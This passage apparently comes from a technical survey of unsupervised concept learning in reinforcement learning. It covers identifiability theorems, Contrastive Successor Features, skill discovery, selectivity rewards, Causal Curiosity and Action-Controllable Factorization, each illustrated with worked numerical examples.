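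Belikov thinks that all information-based rewards encourage camping and that changing the agent alone probably won't fix this. That seems too broad for learning progress and information gain about rules, since both run out once the agent has mastered the toy. It is more plausible for empowerment. But hunger also lets a designer specify what matters. If an agent that needs to eat formed a concept of food, the experimenters would have to count that need among the things they had supplied.

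## Theory: what an objective can determine without labels or words

An intrinsic reward can lead an agent to informative experience, but whether the agent learns useful internal variables from it also depends on the training loss. Theorists study what the loss would produce with unlimited data and perfect training. They call the true factors of variation identifiable if every optimal solution recovers them, up to a specified kind of transformation such as a change of scale. A learner trained only on an unordered collection of pictures has no such guarantee.

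### Pictures alone cannot single out the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for data that come from two or more independent factors. The case of two normally distributed factors shows why. Suppose each picture shows a block on a table, where x is its sideways position and y its distance from the viewer. Both are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

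u = (x + y)/√2

v = (y − x)/√2

The probability density of a position is

p(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) / 2π

The joint density of x and y depends only on x² + y², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A block at x = 1, y = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0, and either pair of numbers is enough to redraw the picture. A learner that stores u and v fits the data exactly as well as one that stores x and y, even though moving the block sideways changes both u and v.

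The normal distribution makes this easy to see because it looks the same from every angle, but the theorem also covers distributions without that symmetry, such as factors spread evenly over a square. In every case, there are infinitely many ways to re-encode the factors so that each new variable depends on all the old ones while the distribution of the data stays the same. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs assumptions about the model, which select one solution, and assumptions about the data, which make that solution the right one.

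The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could pick out the good models only by checking them against the true factors, which an agent in Bengio's test would not have. Better disentanglement didn't noticeably reduce the number of examples a model needed to learn later tasks. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, so these experiments are weaker evidence about newer objectives than the theorem is.

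The theorem applies only to unordered samples. A video also shows the order of its frames, which learners can exploit. The theorem therefore establishes that an agent needs more than unordered images, but not that it has to act.

### What an action adds

If the agent pushes the block sideways by 1, x changes by 1 and y stays the same. In the rotated coordinates, the same push changes both u and v by 0.71, in opposite directions. A learner that minimizes the number of variables each action changes will therefore choose x and y.

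A penalty on the sum of absolute changes favors the true axes, whose total is 1, over the rotated ones, whose total is 1.41. A penalty on squared changes would not distinguish the two sets of axes, because 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, the same as 1².

The outcome also depends on which actions the agent has. If its designer had mounted the arm at 45 degrees, each push would change u by 1 and x and y by 0.71 each, and the same preference would select u and v. The learner recovers whatever the agent can change separately. This fits Bengio's assumption that good concepts often correspond to things an agent can change separately, but a designer who provides one action per factor has already supplied much of the answer. The next section describes Action-Controllable Factorization, which builds a method and a theorem on the idea of separate control.

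Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition of disentanglement, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018. That definition starts from symmetries, which are reversible changes that alter some properties of the world and leave others alone, such as moving an object sideways. The representation has to change in step with the world:

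f(g · w) = g · f(w)

Here w is a state of the world, g is a symmetry, such as moving an object, and f is the map from states to representations. Applying g to a state and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding the state and then applying the matching change to its representation. Each kind of symmetry must also affect only its own part of the representation.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that still images can't reveal how the symmetries act. In their example, an agent can step through a series of colours. An unordered pile of photographs would look the same whether the order was red, green, blue or red, blue, green. Ten colours in a closed cycle have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. Recording which colour follows each one determines the order.

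In their own experiment, a disc moves left, right, up and down in a flat world and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. An autoencoder trained on still images found the disc's x and y positions, up to scale, and needed records of moves only to learn what the moves did. Interaction therefore isn't always necessary for finding the coordinates, although by the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, the autoencoder must have had some helpful bias built in.

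A second model learned the coordinates and the effects of moves together, with every move constrained to act linearly. This takes four numbers instead of two, because each coordinate is circular and needs both a cosine and a sine. The experimenters gave each action a matrix of weights but let training change only the part for one axis, so they had decided in advance which variables each action could change.

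"Interaction" also has a fairly weak meaning here. The learner needs triples of an observation, an action and the next observation, which a recording of somebody else's actions would provide. The proof doesn't require the agent to choose its own actions, and guiding that choice is the purpose of an intrinsic reward. The definition also requires symmetries to be reversible. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that eating an item may not qualify. Toppling a tower is another such action, so the definition doesn't cover Bengio's block pile.

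### Contrastive Successor Features

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, connect identifiability to an agent that does choose its own actions, with no task reward. They describe their result as the first identifiability guarantee for representation learning in RL. It concerns Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), a method from Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*

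CSF belongs to a family called mutual information skill learning. An agent in this family learns many skills, and its training favours skills that an observer could tell apart by their results. CSF works as follows:

1. The agent draws a random vector z of length 1, which serves as the name of a skill.
2. The policy receives z along with each observation and acts.
3. An encoder φ turns each observation o into d numbers, called features. Training adjusts φ so that the change in features from one observation to the next, φ(o′) − φ(o), points towards the z in use and away from other values of z.
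4. The policy learns to maximise the reward

r = (φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z

The dot product measures how far the features moved in the direction z. If the features change by (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.8 when z is (1, 0) and −0.8 when z is (−1, 0). Without discounting, the rewards over a whole run add up to (φ(last) − φ(first)) · z, because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent therefore gets the most reward by travelling as far as it can in the direction z, measured in features that it is learning at the same time.

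The encoder's loss treats this as a guessing game. From one step, the model assigns each skill a probability:

q(z | o, o′) = p(z) × exp[(φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z] / (average of the same exponential over all skills)

Suppose there are four skills: east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1). For the step (0.8, 0.6), the model gives 44% to east, 36% to north, 11% to south and 9% to west. The loss is low when the skill in use gets a high probability. The skill z is in effect a label, but the agent drew it at random and no person had to look at the data.

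Zheng and colleagues found that two details of this design were essential. Performance collapsed when they replaced the dot product with other formulas, including one that let a network compare the two observations freely. It also collapsed when they included the loss's averaging term in the reward too. Reizinger and colleagues set out to explain why the dot product matters so much.

### The theorem and its assumptions

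The proof comes from work on classification. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) showed that a classifier can recover hidden factors up to a linear map even when its labels are meaningless, such as a separate number for every image. In CSF, the skill replaces the label, and the change in the true state, s′ − s, replaces the hidden factors.

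The theorem rests on a list of assumptions, some much safer than others.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a simulated robot? |
|---|---|
| Every step changes the true state by the same total amount | Not exactly, since a robot can stand still or fall over |
| The skills point in enough different directions, at least d + 1 of them for d state variables | Yes, if the agent draws enough of them |
| Under skill z, changes in the true state cluster around the direction z | Doubtful |
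| Over all skills together, every direction of change is equally common | Doubtful, but the original proof doesn't need it |
| An ideal observer could tell from a single step which skill was in use | Only roughly, but the original proof doesn't need it |
| The model uses the dot product, and training reaches the lowest possible loss | The first part holds by design; nothing guarantees the second |
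| Different states always produce different observations, through a continuous function | Yes, if the agent observes the state itself; not if a camera image hides speeds or objects |

The clustering assumption does most of the work. It has the form of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere:

p(s′ − s | z) ∝ exp[κ z · (s′ − s)]

where κ sets how tightly the changes cluster. Given this, the proof takes three steps. First, at the lowest possible loss, the model's probability for each skill must equal the true probability. Second, dividing the probability of skill i by that of skill k and taking the logarithm removes the averaging term, which leaves

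(φ(o′) − φ(o)) · (z_i − z_k) = κ (s′ − s) · (z_i − z_k)

Finally, every pair of skills gives one such equation, and with enough different skills the equations have only one solution. In two dimensions, comparing east with west fixes the first feature, and comparing east with north then fixes the second. The change in features must be a linear function of the change in the true state. It follows that the features themselves match the state up to a linear map A, so φ(o) = As. (A constant could be added to φ without affecting any difference, but this is harmless.)

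The dot product makes these equations linear. A model that could compare observations using an arbitrary function might predict the skill equally well with features that have a complicated relation to the state.

Reizinger and colleagues defend the clustering assumption with histograms from Zheng and colleagues. The histograms show changes in two features learned by METRA, the method from which CSF was derived, but the theorem requires the assumption to hold for changes in the true state. Contrastive losses are known to arrange features in similar patterns, so the histograms may reflect the loss and be weak evidence about the state.

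The assumption is also physically implausible for most of a robot's joints, though it is plausible for the robot's position on an open floor. A skill whose direction is "bend the knee" would have to bend the knee further, on average, at every step, and a knee soon reaches its limit.

A less obvious gap in the proof is that the state where a step begins can itself hint at the skill. For example, the agent may mostly visit the eastern side of the floor while using its "east" skill. The logarithm then has an extra term that the proof leaves out. This term disappears only if all skills visit each starting state equally often, which is the opposite of what the reward encourages.

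CSF may still recover the state, but the theorem describes an idealised agent, so experiments are needed to show whether real training comes close to it.

### Why acting at random fails

Reizinger and colleagues prove that a policy with maximum entropy, which picks every action with equal probability, cannot maximise the CSF reward. Such a policy ignores the skill z, so the average change in features, m, is the same for every skill. Skills point equally in all directions, so their average is zero and the expected reward is m · 0 = 0. A policy that moves east when the skill points east earns more. An observer watching the random policy also could not guess the skill from its behaviour.

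This seems to contradict *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), an influential paper on skill learning that favours skills that act as randomly as possible. But its skills must also remain distinguishable, so an agent can act randomly only within the region belonging to its current skill. The proof rules out complete randomness but doesn't show that a small bonus for randomness does harm, although Reizinger and colleagues present the proof as a reason to avoid strong bonuses.

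### Tests in simulated robots

Reizinger and colleagues trained CSF in four settings. In three of them, Half Cheetah, Ant and Quadruped, the agent controlled a simulated legged robot and observed its state directly. In the fourth, it controlled the Quadruped from images. After training, the researchers fitted a linear map between the features and the simulator's true state and computed R², the share of the variation in the state that the map explains, which is 1 for a perfect match.

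With state inputs, both the features and their step-to-step changes matched the state well. With images, the R² was still high for the features but only moderate for their changes. This is awkward because the theorem starts from the changes and derives the features from them.

Small errors may explain the difference. Suppose a position has variance 1 over a run, its change from one step to the next has variance 0.01, and each feature contains independent noise with variance 0.005. Then R² is about 0.995 for the position. Subtracting the features at consecutive steps doubles the noise variance to 0.01, so R² for the change is only 0.5. A high R² is therefore harder to reach for changes than for individual states.

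The tests with state inputs are weak evidence of discovery because the agent received the true variables and its encoder only had to preserve them. Reizinger and colleagues rightly say that this was not guaranteed, since the encoder might have found a shortcut that discarded part of the state. But they added skip connections, which carry a network's input past some of its layers, to help identifiability. Such an encoder might score well even with random weights.

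The image test provided no ready-made variables, language or task rewards. The experimenters still supplied the robot's actions, set the number of features to match the true state, tuned the loss, and judged the learned features against the simulator's own variables. Each world contains one robot and no loose objects, so the agent could not learn, for example, that a tower can collapse. Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how CSF would scale to worlds with more objects, chance events and hidden information.

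In Ant, the experimenters also replaced the unlimited set of random skills with a small fixed set. The agent then explored less, and its features matched the state less well. Larger fixed sets worked. The theorem predicts that too few skills will leave some equations missing, but the reduced exploration could have worsened the match by itself.

### A recovered state is not yet an abstraction

Even a perfect result would not solve the problem of the rotated axes. Rotating all the features and skill vectors by the same angle leaves the dot products, the loss, the reward and the distribution of skills unchanged, so CSF favors neither x and y nor u and v. Taken literally, the clustering assumption does align each skill with the true axes, but nothing in training enforces this, and the theorem as stated guarantees only a linear map.

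A linear map can mix all the variables together, so in a robot with 29 state variables, each feature could depend on all 29. An experimenter with access to the true state can fit a linear probe that undoes the mixing, but the agent doesn't have that access. The mixing matters for the consciousness prior because attending to three features doesn't isolate a knee if each feature depends on the whole body.

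Some researchers add a preference for sparse effects to skill learning. Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery rewards a skill for having a recognisable effect on a target variable and penalises recognisable effects on the others. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) shows that this penalty doesn't always prevent side effects. For example, if every skill knocks over furniture at random, the mess doesn't reveal which skill was used, so no penalty applies. The paper proposes a more direct objective, but both methods need a list of separate variables to target, and obtaining that list was the original problem.

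Perfectly separated variables would still not be enough for what Bengio was looking for. Take two blocks, each 1 unit wide, stacked with an offset of d between their centres. The upper block falls if d is below −0.5 or above 0.5. A linear probe computes a score a × d + b, and its score at d = 0 is always the average of its scores at −0.6 and 0.6, so it can't be low for the stable tower and high for both unstable ones. An agent could therefore recover the position of every block exactly and still have no variable from which a linear probe could predict whether the tower is about to fall.

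Identifiability also conflicts with abstraction, because it requires keeping every factor and an abstraction drops most of them. In the example of ten falling blocks, the full state held up to 66 bits and the useful abstraction at most one. An agent that kept only that one bit would score badly on R².

Reizinger and colleagues varied the number of features in Ant, whose state has 29 variables, and measured both R² and task transfer, which they defined as the best return any sampled skill earned on a task without further training. With fewer features than state variables, a linear map could no longer recover the state, but the agent still did well on the task. Transfer was generally better with fewer features, although it also peaked locally when the number of features equalled the number of state variables. Larger feature spaces may have done worse partly because of training problems, since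 CSF was designed for small feature spaces and proved sensitive to larger ones.

One would expect this if discarding detail is useful. It is less clear what the small feature spaces kept. Position on the floor is a likely candidate, because the reward favours directions in which the agent can keep moving. Keeping only position would be a modest abstraction, since it ignores how the legs move, but R² against the whole state can't detect it.

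### Which skills the objective can find

An abstraction can also be a skill, so it matters which behaviours this kind of training produces. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) answers this question for the basic objective, which maximises the mutual information between skills and the states they lead to.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, a policy is a point such as (0.8, 0.2, 0). The points that policies can reach form a shape with flat sides and corners, called a polytope. Any task that rewards being in certain states has an optimal policy at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some task. A complete set of skills would therefore include a policy at every corner.

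Mutual information equals the average distance between each skill's point and the average of all the skills, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Maximising it selects only the corners farthest from that average. So each skill the agent learns is optimal for some task, but the agent may not learn every such skill.

For example, suppose an agent can visit a left room, a middle room with a toy, and a right room. Each of its three actions has a fixed probability of sending it to each room, whatever room it is in now.

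| Action | Left | Middle | Right | Distance from average, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |
| B | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
| C | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.15 |

The best solution uses A and B equally, which gives an average of 40%, 20% and 40%. C is so close to this average that including it would lower the mutual information. Yet C is the best policy for any task that involves the toy, because it puts the agent there twice as often.

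Adding more skills doesn't solve this. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences, the objective yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, and any extra skills are duplicates. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the agent would learn at most ten distinct skills, but there could be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners.

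They also prove that the average of the skills that maximise mutual information is the best starting point if an opponent picks the worst possible task after training and the agent is penalised for moving away from its starting distribution of states. This assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly, but in practice it can only adjust its policy and observe which states result.

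Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills rather than their average. Skills used this way should be diverse and easy to tell apart, but maximum mutual information guarantees neither. They replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Their procedure repeatedly looks for the policy farthest from any mixture of the skills found so far. In the example, once it had found A and B, it would find C. They prove that the procedure eventually finds every corner, and the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this result.

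The procedure needs one round per corner, which could mean a million rounds in the world with ten states. A complete catalogue of that size would be the opposite of an abstraction, because the agent would still have to work out which few behaviours matter. The Wasserstein distance also requires a measure of how far apart two situations are, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may take strong prior knowledge. If the measure adds up how far each block has moved, a tower that slides intact across the room counts as a bigger change than one that collapses on the spot.

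## Experiments in small worlds whose factors are known

In small simulated worlds, experimenters can compare the variables an agent learns with the true factors. Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues began such experiments in 2017. Later that year, in his paper on the consciousness prior, Bengio wrote that researchers could combine their objective with the prior.

### A reward for changing one thing at a time

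Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, turned the idea of separate control into a reward called selectivity. (The Bengio who comes first here is Emmanuel; Yoshua is a co-author.) The agent has several features, f_1, f_2 and so on, and a separate policy for each. Policy k earns

sel_k = |change in f_k| / (sum of the absolute changes in all features)

Suppose a policy pushes a block sideways by 1. If the features are x and y, the policy for x receives a reward of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same push changes both features by 0.71, so the reward is 0.71/1.41 = 0.5. The encoder also learns to increase selectivity, so the same formula shapes both the agent's behaviour and its representation. A second loss, for rebuilding the image from the features, discourages the encoder from discarding information.

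In the first test, the agent received images of a 2 by 2 square on a small grid and could move it in four directions. Two of the learned features tracked the square's x position and two tracked its y position, one for each direction of movement. An ordinary autoencoder also reconstructed the images correctly, but its features did not separate x from y. A longer paper, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), reports that the method still worked when up to half of the agent's actions failed or were replaced by random ones.

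A numbered list of features works only if every scene contains the same objects. If feature 3 means "the colour of the circle", it has no clear meaning in a scene with two circles or none. Bengio and colleagues connect this to the binding problem in neuroscience, the problem of representing a red circle and a blue square without confusing them with a red square and a blue circle. A pile with a varying number of blocks would cause the same problem.

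*Independently Controllable Factors* therefore replaces the numbers with vectors. For each scene, a network generates vectors φ, each standing for one change that the agent could make there. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, reward the agent for making a change that fits the chosen vector better than it fits the others:

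S(h, φ) = E[ log( A(h′, h, φ) / average of A(h′, h, φ′) over all candidates φ′ ) ]

Here h and h′ are the representations before and after the agent acts, and A scores how well the change from h to h′ fits a candidate. Suppose the four candidates are right, left, up and down, and the agent has chosen "right".

| Outcome | Scores for right, left, up, down | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits only "right" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
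| Fits "right" and "up" equally | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Fits all four equally | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | log 1 = 0 |
| Fits "up" much better than "right" | 0.1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.275 | log 0.36 ≈ −1.01 |

With four equally likely candidates, the reward cannot exceed log 4. Thomas and colleagues show that its average is also at most the mutual information between the chosen factor and the representation that follows. Selectivity is therefore related to empowerment and has the same weakness. An agent that has mastered a light switch can keep earning the full reward by flicking it.

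### What the selective agents recovered

The later experiments used MazeBase, a collection of simple two-dimensional games, but the agent did not have to win them. It controlled a red circle and received images of 64 by 64 pixels. It could make the four ordinary moves, a duplicate "up" move, and a combined "down and left" move. The encoder compressed each image into two numbers, and training combined selectivity with the reconstruction loss.

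Afterwards, horizontal moves shifted the representation in one direction and vertical moves in a perpendicular direction. The duplicate "up" shared a factor with the original, and the diagonal move got no factor of its own, so the agent had evidently not just assigned one factor to each move.

The reconstruction loss was probably responsible for much of this result. In a maze where little but the circle moves, any two numbers that are enough to redraw the image must contain the circle's position, so selectivity was needed only to find the right directions.

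Those directions may not match the individual variables either. The paper notes that the final layer of its factor network places the changes at the corners of a hypercube. With two variables, the corners are points like (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so a single move changes both variables, as in the rotated coordinates. An experimenter could still read off x and y easily, but an agent that attended to only one variable would not isolate x or y.

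A simpler experiment gives better evidence for selectivity because it omitted the reconstruction loss. A grid held two handwritten digits, one always odd and the other always even, and each of eight actions moved one digit in one direction. For each of the digits' four coordinates, at least one feature followed the true value almost linearly. Learning was slower than with reconstruction, but it worked from raw pixels, without words or task rewards. The odd-and-even rule suggests that the digits varied. If so, the features had to track the odd digit whatever its shape, which is a modest abstraction.

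The designers still gave the agent a large hint through its actions. It had exactly eight, one for changing each of the four positions in each of two directions. The evidence consists of plots of features against true positions, so it is hard to say how much better the trained encoder did than one with random weights.

Thomas and colleagues also tried behaviours lasting several steps. In a 4 by 4 maze, one policy moved two squares down to a switch and then toggled it repeatedly. When a random action pushed the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back. This looks like a goal-directed skill, since the agent recovered from the interruption instead of replaying a fixed sequence of moves.

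But the factor network kept generating only some of the possible changes, a failure known as mode collapse. The objective favours variety, because four distinct factors earn log 4 each and two earn only log 2, but an agent can't learn this if it never tries a third factor. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the learning algorithm is unstable, that policies often settle on a single action too early, and that the many parts need a lot of tuning. They also suspect that the strict independence requirement is too severe.

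*Independently Controllable Factors* ends by asking how people choose what to play with, and suggests that we are drawn to objects we do not yet know how to control. Laversanne-Finot (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, used learning progress to choose an agent's goals. The agent set itself goals in a learned representation and favoured the parts where it was improving. It explored better when the representation was disentangled. Its progress also revealed which features it could control independently, because practice does not help an agent steer a distractor that moves by itself. The benefit depended on a disentangled representation, so curiosity was not the only source of the structure.

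### Causal Curiosity: inventing experiments

Selectivity can identify only the factors an agent can change. A robot cannot change a block's mass, but it can learn whether the block is heavy by trying to lift it. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for inventing this kind of experiment.

The agent performs the same sequence of actions in several worlds, each with a different block, and sorts the outcomes into two groups. Its reward is

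r = (smallest distance between outcomes in different groups) − (largest distance within group 1) − (largest distance within group 2)

Suppose five blocks rise by 0, 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm when the agent tries to lift them. The obvious split gives 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. If a push makes the same blocks slide by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm, the best that any split can do is −4. The agent will therefore prefer lifting. (The actual distance compares whole trajectories, not single heights.)

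The formula is based on the idea that an outcome with few causes should have a short description. How far a block slides depends on its mass, its size and the friction beneath it, whereas the outcome of a well-executed lift depends mainly on mass. Outcomes that fall into two tight groups suggest that the experiment has isolated one cause.

To find a good sequence of six control signals, the agent tries each of 30 candidates in every training world, keeps the best tenth, and draws new candidates similar to those. It repeats this ten times. The representation is a label, 0 or 1, for the group each block falls into. The agent then looks for another experiment within each group, which gives each block a second label, and so on.

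No designer rewarded any of the movements that the agents learned. When only mass varied, the simulated three-fingered robot learned to grip a block and lift it, in some runs with support from a wall. To tell cubes from spheres, it learned a gentle push that made the spheres roll. Agents with other simulated bodies learned movements that tested their own mass, such as a hop or a front flip.

"Heavy" in this sense is a real abstraction because it covers blocks of different sizes and shapes, ignores exact weights, and lets the robot predict what will happen if it tries to lift something. It is also relative to the robot's own strength, as a concept used for control should be.

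The experimenters still supplied a lot. They gave the agent the block's position and orientation as numbers, so it did not have to discover that there was a block, and each world contained only one. The simulator let the agent repeat the same actions in every world. The experimenters varied only mass, size and shape, held friction and gravity constant, and fixed the number of groups at two.

In one test, the experiment the agent learned depended on which coordinates the reward used. When Sontakke and colleagues computed the reward from only the block's x coordinate, the agent learned to judge mass by pushing the block along x. When they used only its height, the agent learned to lift it. The reward led the agent to a good experiment, but only among those whose results showed up in the coordinates the designers had chosen.

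The invented behaviours were useful for later tasks. A standard planner needed about 2.5 times as much data to learn similar behaviours from a task reward as the agent needed to invent them. Combining the curiosity and task rewards from the start worked less well, because the lifting task requires the robot to raise every block, while the curiosity reward is highest when some blocks are raised and others stay down.

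Sontakke and colleagues also tested whether the labels help a policy handle heavier blocks than it was trained on. They trained a policy to place and orient blocks weighing 0.1 to 0.5 kg, with the heavy-or-light label as one of its 57 input numbers, then tested it on blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. Over ten runs, it clearly outperformed a policy with the same training but no label, and another trained only on the test blocks.

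This shows that knowing something about mass helps, but the comparison favours the curious agent because the other policies worked from the current observation alone, which does not reveal mass directly. A better control would provide a label from a random action sequence, to test whether the experiment the agent invented was any better than random actions. In a further task, the agent stacked two blocks of different masses into a stable tower. This resembles Bengio's block pile, but a task reward taught the agent that stability mattered.

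The method also needs many more experiments as the number of factors grows, because the number of experiments doubles at each level and would reach 1,024 with ten levels. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a human experimenter who varies one factor at a time faces the same problem.

### Action-Controllable Factorization: comparing an action with doing nothing

Causal Curiosity started from coordinates. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, start from images and return to the factors that an agent can change. They judge that the selectivity agents had limited success even in aligning a representation of a two-dimensional grid with the true positions. Their own method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares the effect of each action with what happens when the agent does nothing:

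ratio = P(next state | action) / P(next state | no action)

They illustrate this with a lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. To put numbers on it, suppose that if nobody touches the lamp, it has a 5% chance of being on a moment later and, independently, a 10% chance of being set to warm light. Pressing the power switch raises the first chance to 95% and leaves the second alone. The ratios for two possible outcomes are

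on and warm: (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10) = 19

on and cold: (0.95 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90) = 19

The colour and the distortion from the camera cancel out. The only information a classifier needs to recognise the effect of the power switch is whether the lamp is on.

ACF gives each latent variable its own scoring function and adds the scores to estimate how likely a next state is. For every action, a classifier built from these scores learns to distinguish that action's effects from those of other actions. Two further losses train the model to identify the true next state among alternatives and to predict which action the agent took.

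A theorem states when this recovers the true factors. It has four main conditions:

- The possible states form a connected space without gaps, and the images correspond to them smoothly and one to one.
- For every factor, some action has an effect that differs from what would have happened anyway.
- The learned scores match the true probabilities.
- In the learned representation, each action differs from doing nothing in the score of at most one variable.

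If all four hold, each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true factor. This guarantee is stronger than the one for CSF, which allows a linear map to mix all the factors.

The last condition matters most, and it applies to the solution that training finds rather than to the world. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that their classifiers push training towards such a solution. Some of their test worlds also break the assumptions. Positions on a grid have gaps between them, and in Taxi, where a cab carries a passenger to a destination, driving with the passenger on board moves both the cab and the passenger.

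To measure success, they trained a small network for each pair of learned variable i and true factor j to predict j from i alone. The R² values form a matrix. If the factors are independent and the representation is perfect, the matrix can be reordered to have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For the block on the table in rotated coordinates, all four entries would be 0.5, because each rotated coordinate explains half the variation in x and half in y. This measure detects mixing that a linear probe on the whole representation would undo.

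ACF separated the factors better than three other methods in Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey (where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door). In FourRooms, "forward" changes x or y depending on which way the agent faces, which makes the factors harder to separate. One competing method, which assumes that an action affects the same variables everywhere, struggled there.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used DoorKey, the hardest world, to test which parts of the method mattered. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five runs. The second column averages the diagonal values, and the third averages the largest off-diagonal value for each variable.

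| Version | Diagonal (higher is better) | Off the diagonal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Without guessing the action | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| Without recognising the next state | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

Even the full method is far from the ideal, partly because the score includes the position of the door, which no action can change and which the theorem does not guarantee will be recovered. But even if the door's entry were zero, the other six diagonal entries would average only 0.66.

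The ratio loss, the distinctive part of ACF, made little difference here. Removing it lowered the diagonal score by 0.057, about one and a half standard errors with five runs per version, and slightly improved the other score. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that every loss plays an important role, but that seems too strong for the ratio loss.

The ablation doesn't refute the basic idea, though, because the loss for guessing the agent's action contains much the same contrast. To guess the action, the model has to compare the scores for all actions, including doing nothing. A fairer test would remove both sources of contrast at once, and none of the reported versions does so.

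In a journal version of the paper, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026) report perfect disentanglement in a plain two-dimensional space, the world that best fits the theorem. They add a test in Taxi which shows that the learned factors are useful for planning as well as recognisable. World models built on ACF's variables came close in quality to models built on variables chosen by an expert.

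ACF learns factors without language or task rewards, from ordinary images of 32 by 32 pixels. But it does not test an intrinsic reward, because it learns from a fixed set of 150,000 recorded transitions and uses no curiosity reward to guide what is recorded. The designers also matched the number of variables to each world and provided the option of doing nothing, along with ready-made actions such as "pick up" and "open", which an infant does not start with.

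### Whether anyone has tested the consciousness prior itself

ACF, Causal Curiosity and the selectivity agents all lack the small attended state that is central to Bengio's design. Zhao and colleagues' planning agent has one, and their experiments are the most direct follow-up.

Their design suggests an answer to Bengio's open question of how to keep attention from settling on trivial predictions. Attention determines which inputs the model uses, but the model must still predict the entire next state, so attending to a blank wall does not help when the agent is about to move.

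This worked well in their grid worlds. Prediction errors for irrelevant cells fell very quickly, and the attended set soon covered nearly all the relevant objects. When the agent considered stepping forward, it attended to the lava cell in front of it. Limits of four and eight objects worked best of the four sizes tried, and every limit worked better than no limit. The advantage on unfamiliar layouts remained when the experimenters coloured the cells at random as a distraction.

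They also ran baselines of the kind Bengio had recommended in 2017, including an agent that learned without a world model and one that trained on extra experience from a perfect simulator. The perfect simulator did not significantly improve performance on unfamiliar layouts. Accurate predictions were evidently not enough, and how the agent used them also mattered.

However, the main agent learned from a task reward throughout. Even the variant that began with a million random moves may have received task information during those moves, because its model includes a part that predicts rewards and the end of an episode. Episodes ended when the agent touched lava or reached the goal, so the endings alone would have revealed that lava and the goal mattered.

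To test whether this variant had just needed more training, Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison that didn't count the million random moves toward its training budget. It still did not match the agent that learned everything together. They conclude that unsupervised learning of a world model fell short in this setting, but not that it is useless in general.

Later work moved further from the 2017 question. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the consciousness prior and presents Skipper, a system that breaks a task into smaller ones and attends only to what matters for each. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), brings this work together and adds a component that rejects impossible subgoals. The thesis aims to solve unfamiliar tasks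 rather than to discover concepts without any task.

None of these studies combines all the parts of Bengio's proposal.

| Study | Input | How the agent chose actions while learning | Task reward | Small attended state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Images | To earn selectivity | None | No |
| Sontakke and colleagues | Block's position and orientation | To earn causal curiosity | None until the transfer tasks | No |
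| Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues | Images | Fixed set of recorded transitions | None while learning factors | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, main agent | Ready-made grid cells | To solve the task | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, two-stage variant | Ready-made grid cells | At random, then to solve the task | Unclear at first, then yes | Yes |

Each ACF run took about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, so computing time does not seem to be what keeps researchers from adding a small attended state, letting an intrinsic reward gather the data, and comparing the result with data from random actions.

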